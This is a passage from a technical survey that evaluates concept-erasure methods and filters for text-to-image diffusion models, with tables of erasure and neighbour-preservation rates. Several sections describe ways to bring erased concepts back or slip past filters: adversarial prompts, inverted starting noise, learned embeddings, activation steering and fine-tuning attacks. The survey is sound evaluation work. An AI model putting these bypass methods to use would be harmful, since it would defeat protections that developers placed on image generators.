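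Movement is also a poor measure of damage to images. The next table uses Wang and colleagues' figures for neighbouring concepts. The last column gives the classifier's success rate on those concepts after erasure, as a percentage of its rate on the base model's images.

| Erased concept | Method | Average movement | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | ESD | 235.4 | 93.5% |
| dog | STEREO | 257.0 | 1.8% |
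| castle | ESD | 128.4 | 83.0% |
| castle | STEREO | 75.9 | 32.0% |

For dogs, the two methods moved the activations by similar amounts, but STEREO erased the neighbouring concepts while ESD left them almost intact. For castles, STEREO moved the activations less than ESD but caused more damage. The value of $\gamma$ alone therefore doesn't show whether the pictures have been damaged.

### Thirteen methods on the same test

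The experiments are informative even without the theorem. Wang and colleagues applied thirteen erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, targeting dog, bear, horse, cat and castle separately. For each method and target, they generated 100 images from prompts that named the concept and 100 to 235 from indirect prompts. They wrote the indirect prompts using words that often appear alongside the concept in web captions, such as "moat" and "drawbridge" for castles. They also generated images of related concepts and unrelated ones, such as cactuses and jellyfish. A CLIP-based classifier then gave every image one of 65 labels.

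The table shows averages over the five targets for four of the methods. The first two numeric columns are concept rates, and the others are recognition as a percentage of the base model's level.

| Method | Named prompts | Indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 19.4% | 10.5% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT | 17.4% | 24.5% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| SLD | 0.4% | 0.5% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
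| STEREO | 0.2% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

The base model's rate on the indirect prompts was 58.7%. On average, none of the thirteen methods both kept the named-prompt rate below 10% and preserved more than 80% of the neighbours. TRUST came closest, with a named-prompt rate of 5.8% and 76.4% of neighbours preserved. Methods of the same type could give different results. SLD and SEOT both leave the network's weights unchanged, but SLD erased far more thoroughly and did more damage.

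All these concept rates are averages, although Wang and colleagues call the indirect rate their "worst-case proxy" for $\varepsilon$. STEREO left horses in 7.5% of about 200 images from indirect prompts, or roughly 15 images. This could mean that every prompt has a rate near 7.5%, or that 15 prompts always produce a horse and the others never do, in which case the true $\varepsilon$ is 1. An average gives only a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. Using it in the theorem also overstates the unavoidable damage, because the theorem's bound shrinks as $\varepsilon$ rises.

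The choice of neighbours creates a larger problem. All five neighbours for "dog" are dogs: puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. When STEREO removed them along with "dog", its score for preserved neighbours fell to 1.8%, its worst result on any of the five targets. But a model that can no longer draw dogs shouldn't draw labradors either. Saha and colleagues, who tested whether erasing "vehicle" also removed cars and buses, would have counted the same result as a success. For "horse", the neighbours include mares, stallions and foals, and mares alone account for 0.78 of the estimated overlap of 0.81.

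The same ambiguity affects the concept rates. The classifier chooses a single label from a list that includes "mare", "stallion" and "mustang" as well as "horse". If it labels a picture of a horse "stallion", the picture counts as a successful erasure. The measured rates may therefore understate how often the erased models still draw horses.

Cats provide a cleaner comparison, because lynxes, leopards, tigers and cheetahs aren't domestic cats and only "kitten" is a subtype. On indirect prompts, the base model produced cats in 96% of images. ESD reduced this to 38% and preserved 87% of the neighbours, while AdvUnlearn reduced it to zero and preserved 72%, which suggests a trade-off. STEREO did worse than AdvUnlearn on both measures, leaving cats in 7% of images and preserving only 28% of the neighbours, so its extra damage to lynxes and tigers wasn't necessary to erase cats.

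Castle, the target with the lowest $\kappa$ of the five, seems easier to erase. SEOT reduced castles to 2% of images from named prompts while preserving 98% of neighbours such as palaces and cathedrals. But the base model produced castles in only 9.5% of images from indirect prompts, and SEOT reduced this only to 6.5%. AdvUnlearn is a better example of success. It left no castles in images from named prompts and castles in 1% of images from indirect ones, while preserving 83% of neighbours. By contrast, neither method achieved both 90% erasure and 80% preservation for dogs.

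Wang and colleagues added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car to check whether the pattern depended on comparing animals with a building. Across four methods, the average share of neighbours preserved fell from 65.0% for snakes ($\kappa=0.37$) to 58.8% for cars ($\kappa=0.83$), and the correlations for individual methods were mostly modest. As before, many of these neighbours are subtypes. ESD meets both the 90% and 80% thresholds for snakes, but every neighbour is a kind of snake, including the cobra and the python, and a model that still draws those hasn't removed snakes under a ceiling that holds for every prompt.

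Results from other image generators also suggest that damage concentrates near the target. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, ESD preserved 90.9% of neighbours when erasing cat, 85.0% when erasing castle and 77.1% when erasing dog. Their $\kappa$ values predict this order, although castle's $\kappa$ was 0.72 on SDXL and only 0.27 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On FLUX, which combines text and image information differently, ESD preserved only 36% to 41% of neighbours but at least 95% of unrelated concepts. Wang and colleagues couldn't test the role of $\kappa$ on FLUX because their substitute measure gave values near 1 even for airplanes and teapots.

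### Subtracting the concept from each prompt

Instead of editing the network, a developer can inspect every prompt before generation begins. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, subtract the unwanted concept from the prompt's text embedding $e$:

$$e'=e-\hat\rho\,\Delta e,\qquad \Delta e=\phi(\text{"horse"})-\phi(\text{""}).$$

Here $\phi$ is the text encoder and $\hat\rho$ is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how strongly the prompt contains the concept. To calculate it, they take the cosine similarity $\alpha$ between $e$ and $\Delta e$ and apply a steep S-shaped function,

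$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta)/w}}.$$

In this formula only, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. For objects, the method uses $\beta=-0.12$ and $w=0.02$, so a similarity of −0.06 gives $\hat\rho\approx0.95$, and −0.18 gives about 0.05. If $\hat\rho$ is below 0.5, the method doesn't change the embedding.

This switch can preserve other concepts exactly. If "a horse" is above the threshold and "a donkey" is just below it, the switch affects only the horse prompt, however similar their activations are. The entanglement proof assumes such selective treatment can't happen. But the method has to detect the concept in the prompt, and with a prompt like "a horse beside a castle", it may remove other content along with the horse, such as the castle.

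Their completeness theorem aims to show that the remaining concept rate is small. Let $g(e)$ be the concept rate for embedding $e$, and let $e^*$ be the embedding of the same prompt with the concept removed. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The similarity $\alpha$ separates most prompts that contain the concept from most that don't, so that $\hat\rho$ is usually within $\delta$ of the correct value.
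- Subtraction with the correct value gives an embedding within a distance $\xi$ of $e^*$.
- The concept rate changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance between embeddings.

When the estimate of $\hat\rho$ is accurate, the edited embedding is within $\xi+\delta\|\Delta e\|$ of $e^*$, so

$$g(e')\le g(e^*)+\lambda\,(\xi+\delta\|\Delta e\|).$$

With invented values of $\lambda=0.1$, $\xi=0.3$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\|\Delta e\|=4$, the last term is 0.05.

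The proof then sets $g(e^*)=0$, on the grounds that an embedding without the concept can't produce it. But an indirect prompt can produce a concept it doesn't mention. "A jockey at a racetrack" doesn't mention a horse, so there is nothing to remove and $e^*$ is the original embedding. Its base rate is 0.60, and the corrected bound is at least 0.60. Xiong and colleagues give a counterexample themselves in another appendix, where the prompt "a road" still produces trees after they try to erase "tree". They attribute this to the network's strong association between roads and trees.

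The assumption about $\hat\rho$ also covers most prompts, not all. Xiong and colleagues tested it on a few varied concepts, including "chair" and "Van Gogh", with 100 prompts that contained each concept, 100 that used a synonym or close variant, and 100 that replaced it with something unrelated. The similarities separated well. However, someone trying to get around the method would search for prompts on the wrong side of the threshold, where the method makes no change. The theorem accounts for these failures with a small extra term for their probability, averaged over a population of prompts. A particular prompt that evades detection could still have a concept rate close to 1.

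The paper supports its assumption that $\xi$ is small by citing the method's high success rate in experiments. This is circular, because the theorem is supposed to explain that success. The theorem doesn't give a numerical ceiling until someone measures $\xi$ and $\lambda$ separately.

Xiong and colleagues deal with indirect prompts by adding a second stage. An image detector checks the first picture, and if it finds the concept, the system subtracts that concept from the original embedding and generates another picture. They also prove that a sufficiently small subtraction in the right direction reduces the risk, if the risk varies smoothly. The theorem doesn't specify how low the risk will be, and the reduction is measured from the original prompt's risk, not from the level after the first subtraction, which had already failed.

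On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the NudeNet detector counted 751 exposed body parts from the base model. The reported total fell to 47 with subtraction alone and to 1 after Xiong and colleagues added the second stage. But NudeNet also decided which images needed a second attempt, so any nudity it tended to miss was likely to go uncorrected and uncounted. The object experiments avoided this by using a different detector for the final score. On paraphrased prompts, such as one about "a sleek jetliner" for "airplane", the concept rate averaged over ten objects was 6.4% without the second stage and 2.0% with it.

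Attacks test a ceiling for every prompt better than averages over ordinary prompts do, because they search for bad cases. Ring-A-Bell, an attack that rewrites prompts to bring back erased concepts, succeeded in 4 of 380 attempts (1.05%) even without the second stage, compared with 3.95% against MACE, a fine-tuning method. Those four successes are enough to show that the ceiling fails on some inputs. A second attack, which used knowledge of the model, never succeeded, but this shows only that it found no such prompt.

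### Checking every finished image

A detector that examines the finished image can catch horses from indirect prompts as easily as those from named ones. Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, built such a filter from CLIP. It compares the image with an unacceptable phrase and an acceptable one, such as "Grumpy Cat" and "cat". If $s_u$ and $s_a$ are the two cosine similarities, it calculates

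$$P(\text{unacceptable})=\frac{e^{100s_u}}{e^{100s_u}+e^{100s_a}}.$$

Similarities of 0.24 and 0.22 give a probability of about 0.88. The filter replaces any image that is closer to the unacceptable phrase.

Das and colleagues designed Espresso to resist evasion. They contrast it with the filter supplied with Stable Diffusion, which seems to check only whether an image is too close to an unacceptable phrase. An attacker can evade that check by moving the image's embedding away from the phrase in any direction. To evade Espresso, the attacker has to move the embedding towards the acceptable phrase relative to the unacceptable one.

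They also give theoretical bounds on robustness, assuming what they call a hypothetically strong adversary. The filter's geometry shows what a certificate of this type can cover. Let $v$ be the image's embedding, and $u$ and $a$ those of the two phrases, all scaled to length 1. The filter changes its decision only if the image's embedding crosses the boundary between the phrases, which lies at a distance

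$$r=\frac{|v\cdot(u-a)|}{\|u-a\|}.$$

If the similarities are 0.24 and 0.20, and the similarity between the two phrases is 0.68, then $r=0.04/0.8=0.05$. A change to the embedding smaller than 0.05 cannot get this image past the filter.

Such a guarantee applies to one image that the filter classifies correctly. A new prompt can produce a different horse, whose embedding may already be on the wrong side of the boundary. Guaranteeing a ceiling for every prompt would require showing that the filter catches nearly all the horses that any prompt can produce, including cartoons, statues and horses half hidden behind a fence. If the filter consistently missed one of these types, an attacker could ask for that type every time.

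How the system responds to a blocked image also affects the concept rate. Suppose a filter misses 5% of horses and never blocks anything else. The base model draws a horse for "a horse" 95% of the time. If the system replaces each blocked image with a fixed picture, as Espresso does, users see a horse in $0.95\times0.05\approx4.8\%$ of responses. If it instead generates new images until one passes, the rate is

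$$\frac{0.95\times0.05}{0.95\times0.05+0.05}\approx49\%,$$

because only 5% of the base model's images contain no horse. The same detector would therefore meet a 5% ceiling under one policy and fail badly under the other.

On prompts likely to produce nudity, a separate CLIP model gave Espresso's final images an average nudity probability of 0.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for six fine-tuning methods. The prompts didn't name the concept, which may explain why the fine-tuning methods did so poorly. However, a CLIP-based filter has some advantage when another CLIP model scores the results, since the two may make similar mistakes.

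The filter also interfered with ordinary requests. Das and colleagues measured how well images matched harmless prompts, with 1 as the ideal. Espresso scored 0.94 when filtering nudity, but only 0.59 for violence and 0.37 for the film characters Nemo and Captain Marvel. One likely reason is that the filter has to choose between two phrases even when neither fits. A picture of a castle resembles neither "Nemo" nor "fish", but if it is slightly closer to "Nemo", the filter blocks it.

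A sufficiently accurate filter could meet the definition of $\varepsilon$-robust unlearning without removing anything from the image generator. The definition concerns the images that users receive, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can pass every image through the filter. The Espresso filter leaves the generator's weights and activations unchanged, so it also meets $\gamma$-preservation for any positive $\gamma$. This doesn't contradict the entanglement theorem, which assumes that images can't change unless activations do. But anyone who downloads the generator can run it without the filter and generate horses as the base model does. They can also skip Semantic Surgery, which changes the text embedding but not the denoising network.

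## Definitions that allow any embedding, starting noise or partial image

Anyone who downloads an image generator can skip its text encoder and give the denoising network any list of vectors as a text embedding. They can also choose the starting noise, or supply part of a picture for the model to complete. A ceiling over text prompts covers none of this. The natural extension of Wang and colleagues' definition takes the maximum over embeddings as well:

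$$\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[O(G_{\hat\theta}(z,e),c)=1\big]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every embedding }e,$$

where $G_{\hat\theta}(z,e)$ is the image that the erased model produces from starting noise $z$ and embedding $e$. Every prompt has an embedding, so this condition is at least as strict as the ceiling over prompts.

If the user also chooses $z$ and the sampler adds no noise later, the input fully determines the image. The concept rate for each input is then 1 if the image shows a horse and 0 if it doesn't, so any $\varepsilon$ below 1 requires that no input produce a horse.

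A model that can still complete partial images cannot meet this requirement. If a user supplies a photograph of a horse with one pixel missing, any model that keeps the supplied pixels unchanged will return a picture of a horse, whatever it learned in training. A developer could limit how much of a picture users may supply, but would then have to decide how much of a horse a partial image can show before it counts as a picture of a horse.

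### Running the sampler backwards

Free choice of the starting noise leads to nearly the same result. By the earlier fixed-point argument, every finished latent comes from some starting noise if the network's noise estimates stay bounded. To look for that noise, one can rearrange the deterministic sampler's step:

$$z_t=\frac{z_{t-1}-b_t\,\epsilon(z_t,e)}{a_t}.$$

The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TINA+* that standard inversion therefore uses the network's estimate at the known $z_{t-1}$ instead of at $z_t$. Each error is small because neighbouring latents are similar, but the errors build up over the run, especially with an empty prompt. More careful methods reduce these errors.

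The argument doesn't depend on what the network has learned. If a network always predicts zero noise, the sampler only multiplies the starting array by a constant, which is about 14 in Stable Diffusion. A user can divide the latent of a horse photograph by that constant, enter the result as the starting noise and get the horse back. This model therefore fails any definition that allows every starting noise, even though the network contributed nothing to the image.

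Embeddings are a less clear case. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the full embedding has 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers, while the image latent has only 16,384, so an embedding may be large enough to specify a whole picture. Size alone doesn't show that it can, because a network that ignored its embedding would have the same 59,136 input numbers and could draw only one picture from each starting noise. In a real model, the embedding affects the image only through the cross-attention layers, which may respond in the same way to many different embeddings. To achieve a high concept rate, an embedding also has to bring back the concept from most starting noises, whereas an inverted starting noise only has to produce one picture once.

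Limiting the size of the input helps somewhat, because one learned word vector has 768 numbers, far too few for a smooth network to produce every possible picture from a given starting noise. But they may still be enough to describe a large animal with a mane and a long face, which a model could draw using what it learned from pictures of donkeys and zebras.

### Counting only likely starting noises

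In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) propose a repair that excludes starting noises with a low likelihood under the Gaussian distribution the sampler draws from. By their definition, a model has forgotten an image if it can no longer generate it "with a reasonable likelihood", and has forgotten a concept if this is true of every image that shows the concept. They hypothesize that a properly erased model has no high-likelihood starting noise that leads to a high-quality image of the erased concept.

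To test this, they took captioned pictures of an erased concept, ran the erased model backwards from each picture and then forwards again from the noise they had found. They measured how closely the new picture matched the old one using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. A PSNR of 25 decibels, their mark of high quality, corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 5.6% of the full brightness range. They also calculated the negative log-likelihood of each starting noise,

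$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=\tfrac12\|z\|^2+\tfrac D2\log 2\pi,\qquad D=16{,}384.$$

Random draws have an average of about 23,248 and a standard deviation of about 91. Rusanovsky and colleagues found the raw values hard to interpret, so they compared the erased concept's pictures, $E$, with ordinary photographs from the COCO collection, $R$. Their relative distance is

$$d(E,R)=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N))}{\mathrm{EMD}(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N))}.$$

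The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the average amount by which one set of values must shift to match another. Suppose all three sets have the same spread, the noises found for COCO photographs average 23,448, and those for horses average 23,498. Their distances from the third set are 200 and 250, so the relative distance is 1.25. After a successful erasure, the distance for horses should be much larger than the distance for COCO photographs.

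Nine erasure methods applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4 mostly failed this test. Across six concepts, including churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style, Rusanovsky and colleagues could reconstruct the erased pictures at high quality. The largest relative distance was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD. Many of the other values were close to those of the unedited model, and some were below 1. The researchers also found many starting noises that led to the same picture, and concluded that erasing a concept completely may be intractable.

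However, a relative distance near 1 doesn't show that the starting noises are likely. If both sets of pictures averaged 2,000 above random draws, the relative distance would be 1, but both sets would lie about 22 standard deviations from what the sampler normally produces. For nudity erased with EraseDiff, a fine-tuning method, the paper's histogram shows that the likelihoods for both sets differ from those of random draws.

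The likelihood also depends only on the length of $z$. The faint horse from the zero-noise network has a squared length of at most about 84, compared with about 16,384 for a random draw. Its density is therefore higher than a typical draw's, so under the hypothesis, taken literally, it would be a very likely starting noise. The earth mover's distance avoids this mistake by penalising values on both sides of the normal range. But adding the same faint horse to an ordinary random draw changes the squared length by less than it normally varies between draws, so a starting noise can contain a picture and still have a normal likelihood.

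Even if only one random starting noise in a billion produced a horse, each of those noises could still have a typical length. So we can infer little from the existence of such a noise about how often a user would see a horse without looking for one.

None of these measurements shows whether the model or the input supplied the concept. Rusanovsky and colleagues ran the test on the unedited model, and the results show that erasure changed little. But if inversion also reproduced churches on a model that had never seen one, the edited and unedited models would give similar results whether or not the edit had removed anything. The COCO photographs show how the erased model handles other pictures. The missing control is a test of the same church pictures on a model trained without churches. An easier check would use pictures of something that didn't exist when the developers collected the training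 data. If the model reconstructed those as well as it did the churches, from equally likely noise, reconstruction would not be evidence of stored knowledge.

### Reconstruction by an untrained network

Xiang and colleagues tried an extreme version of this control, using an untrained denoising network with random weights. Standard inversion still reproduced the target pictures, and so did an earlier version of their own method, which corrects the approximation errors. The results included recognisable faces of a celebrity.

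The latents on the way gave the problem away. In normal diffusion, the expected squared length of the latent at step $t$ is

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for a clean picture to almost 0 for pure noise. In the random network, the squared length collapsed far below this value, much as it does for the faint horse. TINA+ therefore penalises any latent whose squared length is more than ten standard deviations too small. The faint horse would miss the expected value by about 90. With the penalty in place, none of the three faces that Xiang and colleagues show as examples still passed the identity detector.

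The penalty barely protected the real erased models. In tests of eight methods for erasing churches, TINA+ brought the concept back in 78% to 94% of images, while the strongest text-based attack did so in 4% to 98%. TINA+ succeeded in 78% of images against STEREO and 92% against AdvUnlearn, compared with 10% and 8% for the text-based attack. Xiang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that erasure cuts the link between words and pictures but leaves the visual knowledge in place.

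Another possible explanation for the results is that the input carried most of the picture. That would account for the recovery rate being nearly the same for all eight methods, even though they edit the model in very different ways and text-based attacks succeed against them at very different rates. The examples in the paper recover the target's composition as well as its subject, and the composition must have come from the input, because nothing else specified which church to draw.

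A random network is also too weak a control to rule this out. It contains no information about images, whereas a model trained without churches would still have learned about walls, windows and towers, which might be enough to turn a sufficiently detailed starting noise into a church. The control therefore shows that TINA+ needs a network containing some information about images, but doesn't show that this must include information about churches.

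*ErasureBench* (2026) reports similarly high rates for inverted starting noises. When the edited model was accessible, the concept came back in more than half of the images for nearly all categories. In a black-box setting with an empty prompt, the rate still exceeded 50% for most categories.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues take a different approach and ask what an edit did to the model. They describe avoidance as interference with guidance, and destruction as a fall in the concept's unconditional likelihood, meaning the probability that the model draws it without a prompt. Bayes' rule separates the two:

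$$p(x\mid c)\propto p(x)\,p(c\mid x).$$

Avoidance reduces $p(c\mid x)$, the model's estimate of how well horse pictures match the prompt "a horse", while destruction reduces $p(x)$ for those pictures.

Both can produce the same results on a named prompt. Suppose the base model draws a horse 1% of the time without a prompt, which is odds of 1 to 99. Its rate of 0.95 for "a horse" is odds of 19 to 1, so (ignoring the guidance scale) the prompt multiplies the odds by about 1,881. The erased model's rate of 0.02 could mean that the prompt now only doubles the odds, while horses remain as common as before without a prompt. Or the prompt could still multiply the odds by 1,881, while the unprompted rate has fallen to about one in 92,000. Counting horses in images from an empty prompt would distinguish these cases, but a low count wouldn't prove destruction, because an edit could suppress horses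 for the empty prompt in the same way as for "a horse".

Lu and colleagues therefore tested seven erasure methods with several kinds of probe, using 13 concepts (ten objects and three art styles). The next table shows their recovery rates for four of the methods, as the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The second column shows what each probe adds to the model's usual input.

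| Probe | Information supplied | UCE | ESD-x | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned embedding | a vector fitted to the concept | 71.2 | 65.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial prompt | words chosen to revive the concept | 26.8 | 21.0 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Inpainting | a picture of the concept with its centre masked | 69.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| Completion | the base model's first 5 of 50 steps | 42.7 | 37.8 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
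| Extra noise | nothing about the concept | 21.9 | 30.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Classifier guidance | a push towards the concept at each step | 45.6 | 47.8 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Guidance and extra noise | the same push | 75.6 | 73.3 | 20.3 | 4.1 |

(ESD-x is the version of ESD that edits only the cross-attention layers.)

The inpainting figures are the least informative. The classifier scores the whole image, including the part the experimenters supplied, so it may recognise a church from its edges whatever the model paints in the middle. The four methods' inpainting rates lie within eight points of one another, while their rates with the learned embedding span 70 points. Lu and colleagues highlight Task Vector, an edit that subtracts a learned change from the weights, because it resists adversarial attacks but still completes pictures of erased concepts. However, its inpainting rate of 66.8% is close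 to those of the other methods. Scoring the masked pictures before any model fills them in would show how often the classifier recognises the concept from the supplied part alone.

In the completion probe, the base model begins the picture and the erased model finishes it. The latent that the erased model receives may already contain the rough outline of a church, so a high rate of recognised pictures doesn't show which model supplied the concept. A low rate is more informative, because it means the erased model usually failed to produce the concept even with the base model's help. Models erased with STEREO or gradient ascent rarely finished a picture that the classifier recognised.

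Classifier guidance raises the same difficulty. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the concept in noisy latents, then used it to push each latent towards the concept during generation. Strong enough guidance could produce a horse even if the model contributes little. They also tried 24 guidance strengths, which gives the probe more chances to succeed.

The extra-noise probe is the cleanest of the set because it uses the original prompt and adds random noise at every step, and the noise contains no information about churches or Van Gogh. When UCE and ESD-x produce the concept anyway, the ability to draw it must come from the model. The special noise levels matter less than they appear to in the table, because an ordinary random sampler already gave 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x. These results are further evidence that both methods leave the concept easy to generate.

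Lu and colleagues also increased the strength of each edit gradually and looked at what the model drew when prompted with the concept's name. This test doesn't give a recovery rate. Gradient ascent and Task Vector degraded the concept continuously, as expected if the model were losing it. With ESD, the images changed more abruptly and showed a variety of other things in place of the concept, which fits avoidance better.

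Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence for this is good for UCE and ESD-x, which did badly on every probe, but less clear for STEREO and gradient ascent. Their low rates of recovering erased concepts are consistent with destruction, but a model that has become worse at drawing in general will also recover fewer of them. Their accuracy on unrelated concepts was only about 53% and 52%, compared with 75% for UCE. Under TINA+, STEREO appears to rely on avoidance, with churches in 78% of images. Whether a method appears to have destroyed a concept therefore depends on how much information the input can contain.

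Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, go further inside the network and add a fixed direction to its activations during generation. They derive the direction from the original model, by comparing its responses to pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. As a control, they apply the same numerical values to randomly chosen features. After UCE had erased cats, the cat direction brought them back in 76% of test images and the random one in none. For bicycles, the figures were 100% and 0%. But Monet's style never returned under any of the six erasure methods, and Pikachu returned in at most 25% of images. (These are exploratory results, and each comes from the better of two ways of choosing the layers.)

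The random control shows that not every disturbance of that size brings cats back. It can't show that the edited model had kept the concept, because the direction itself carries information about cats from the original model. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this by listing synthesis of the target from supplied information among the possible explanations. The differences between concepts are evidence that the probe doesn't succeed automatically. They might reflect what each edit left behind, or only how well a single direction can describe a cat or a painting style.

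### The reference as a control

Each of these probes should also be run on the retrained reference model as a control. Suppose that in the horse example the best learned embedding gives a concept rate of 0.70 on the erased model and 0.30 on the reference. If a definition caps the concept rate at $\varepsilon$ for every embedding, both models fail it at any $\varepsilon$ below 0.30.

The reference's 0.30 shows how far an embedding can get using donkeys, zebras and whatever else the model legitimately learned. A rate of 0.30 on the erased model would therefore be no reason to think that it remembered horses. Only the remaining 0.40 speaks for retained knowledge. Writing $r_\theta(e)$ for the concept rate of model $\theta$ given embedding $e$, a definition could limit this difference directly:

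$$\max_e r_{\hat\theta}(e)-\max_e r_{\mathrm{ref}}(e)\le\tau.$$

The best embedding has to be found separately for each model, because separately trained networks can respond differently to the same vector. An embedding found for the erased model might give a rate of only 0.05 on the reference. The difference would then appear to be 0.65, but part of it would be unrelated to horses.

The set of allowed inputs is useful only if the base model and the reference differ widely on it, since otherwise we learn little from where the erased model falls between them. If users may choose any starting noise, both maximums can reach 1, and the difference is zero even for an unedited base model. The comparison is then trivially easy to pass, although a ceiling on the maximum looked impossibly strict. If "a horse" is the only allowed input, the difference is $0.02-0.10=-0.08$, which misses everything that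 the erased model can still do with a better input.

Neither maximum can be measured exactly, because a longer search might find a better embedding for either model. A fair comparison must therefore limit both searches to the same effort. The published experiments instead compare against an unedited model, a network with random weights, or a random direction. Their recovery rates correspond to the 0.70 in the horse example, and the figure corresponding to 0.30 is unknown.

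## No recovery within a limited effort

Anyone who has downloaded a model can change its weights. They can train it on photographs of horses until it draws horses again. This works even on a model that was never trained on horses, so a definition that ruled out all recovery would exclude any model that can still learn. A more realistic definition requires only that recovery fail within a limited amount of effort.

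### An absolute and a relative version

The parts of such a definition appear in several papers, but the two versions below are a synthesis of them. The absolute version names a class $\mathcal A$ of recovery procedures, such as fine-tuning by a stated recipe, and an elicitation budget $B$. Let $r(a,\theta)$ be the concept rate after someone applies procedure $a$ to model $\theta$. The erased model $\hat\theta$ must satisfy

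$$r(a,\hat\theta)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }a\in\mathcal A\text{ with }\mathrm{cost}(a)\le B.$$

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* provides the ceiling over a stated set of attacks but doesn't include an explicit budget.

The relative version compares costs. Let $N_\theta(\rho)$ be the smallest cost at which any procedure in $\mathcal A$ raises the concept rate of model $\theta$ to $\rho$. Recovery must cost at least as much as teaching the concept to the retrained reference:

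$$N_{\hat\theta}(\rho)\ge N_{\mathrm{ref}}(\rho).$$

*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) introduces the comparison with a retrained model. It fixes the amount of effort and compares how much of the concept returns. Theُ synthesis adds a version that fixes how much of the concept must return and compares the effort needed.

Suppose 20 fine-tuning updates restore a rate of 0.5 for "a horse" in the invented erased model, while the reference model takes 200 to reach the same rate. With a ceiling just under 0.5, both models pass the absolute version at a budget of 10 updates and both fail at 500. At 100, only the erased model fails. The relative version doesn't use a budget, and the erased model fails it because restoring the concept takes a tenth as many updates as teaching it to the reference model.

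The verdict also depends on the target and the prompt. For "a horse", the reference starts at 0.10 and the erased model at 0.02. With a target of 0.10, the reference needs no updates, so the erased model passes. On the jockey prompt, the erased model starts at 0.45, already close to 0.5.

Both versions need a preservation requirement, because a model too damaged to learn anything would otherwise pass. That requirement should arguably cover the model's ability to learn other concepts as well as its ability to draw them. If a model with horses erased also took ten times as long as the reference to learn camels, its slowness to relearn horses would be weak evidence that horses in particular had been removed.

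### What counts as effort

A budget can count queries, gradient steps in a search for an input, example images or fine-tuning updates. A query needs no access to the weights. A gradient step on an embedding needs the weights but leaves them unchanged, while a fine-tuning update can change hundreds of millions of them. An example image shows what the concept looks like.

Even counts of fine-tuning steps may not be comparable across procedures. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) restored a model's ability to draw cassette players in two ways on the same graphics card. One procedure used 500 steps and took about 245 seconds. The other used about 200 steps and took 369 seconds, so which one needs less effort depends on whether effort is measured in steps or time.

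A budget of updates also doesn't limit what each update contains. Someone could save the difference between the base model's weights and the reference's, then add it to the reference in a single update. The reference would become the base model and draw horses at a rate of 0.95. The class $\mathcal A$ therefore has to exclude procedures that supply the concept themselves, or the budget has to limit how much information they supply. Ordinary fine-tuning falls in between, since its example images supply part of the concept.

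### How quickly erased concepts return

Liu and Zhang tested ESD and UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and five painters' styles. Their first procedure was DreamBooth, a personalisation technique that ties a rare word to a small set of example pictures. Their second, ESD-Attack, reverses ESD's training goal. To restore churches, it trains the model's noise prediction for "a photo of a church" towards

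$$\epsilon(\text{building})+\gamma\,[\epsilon(\text{church})-\epsilon(\varnothing)],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the ten objects, on average. The base model's figure was 74.88%.

| Erasure method | After erasure | After ESD-Attack | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

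With a budget of 500 steps, both methods fail the absolute version for any reasonable $\varepsilon$. Liu and Zhang also conclude that the models still held the concepts in dormant form, which these figures don't establish. The formula for ESD-Attack uses one symbol for the model that supplies the three predictions and another for the erased model. If the first refers to the base model, the attack copies churches from a model that can still draw them. The results after ESD would fit this, because most objects returned to within a few points of the base model's rate. But Liu and Zhang say elsewhere that the erased model supplies these predictions, which would make the recovery much stronger evidence that it had retained the concepts.

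DreamBooth's example pictures also taught the model something new. After ESD had erased Rembrandt's style, DreamBooth raised the style's similarity score to 0.870. The base model had scored only 0.186, so the increase can't all be recovery. For golf balls, which UCE had barely erased, DreamBooth lowered the recognition rate from 68.5% to 15%. Because these experiments have no retrained model for comparison, they give the equivalent of the 20 updates in the horse example but not the 200.

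Liu and Zhang also state a formal criterion. A concept isn't genuinely removed if a small change to the weights, together with some change of prompt, gives it a positive probability. They don't say how small the change must be. With a sampler that adds Gaussian noise at every step, every image already has positive probability, so even the retrained reference fails the criterion.

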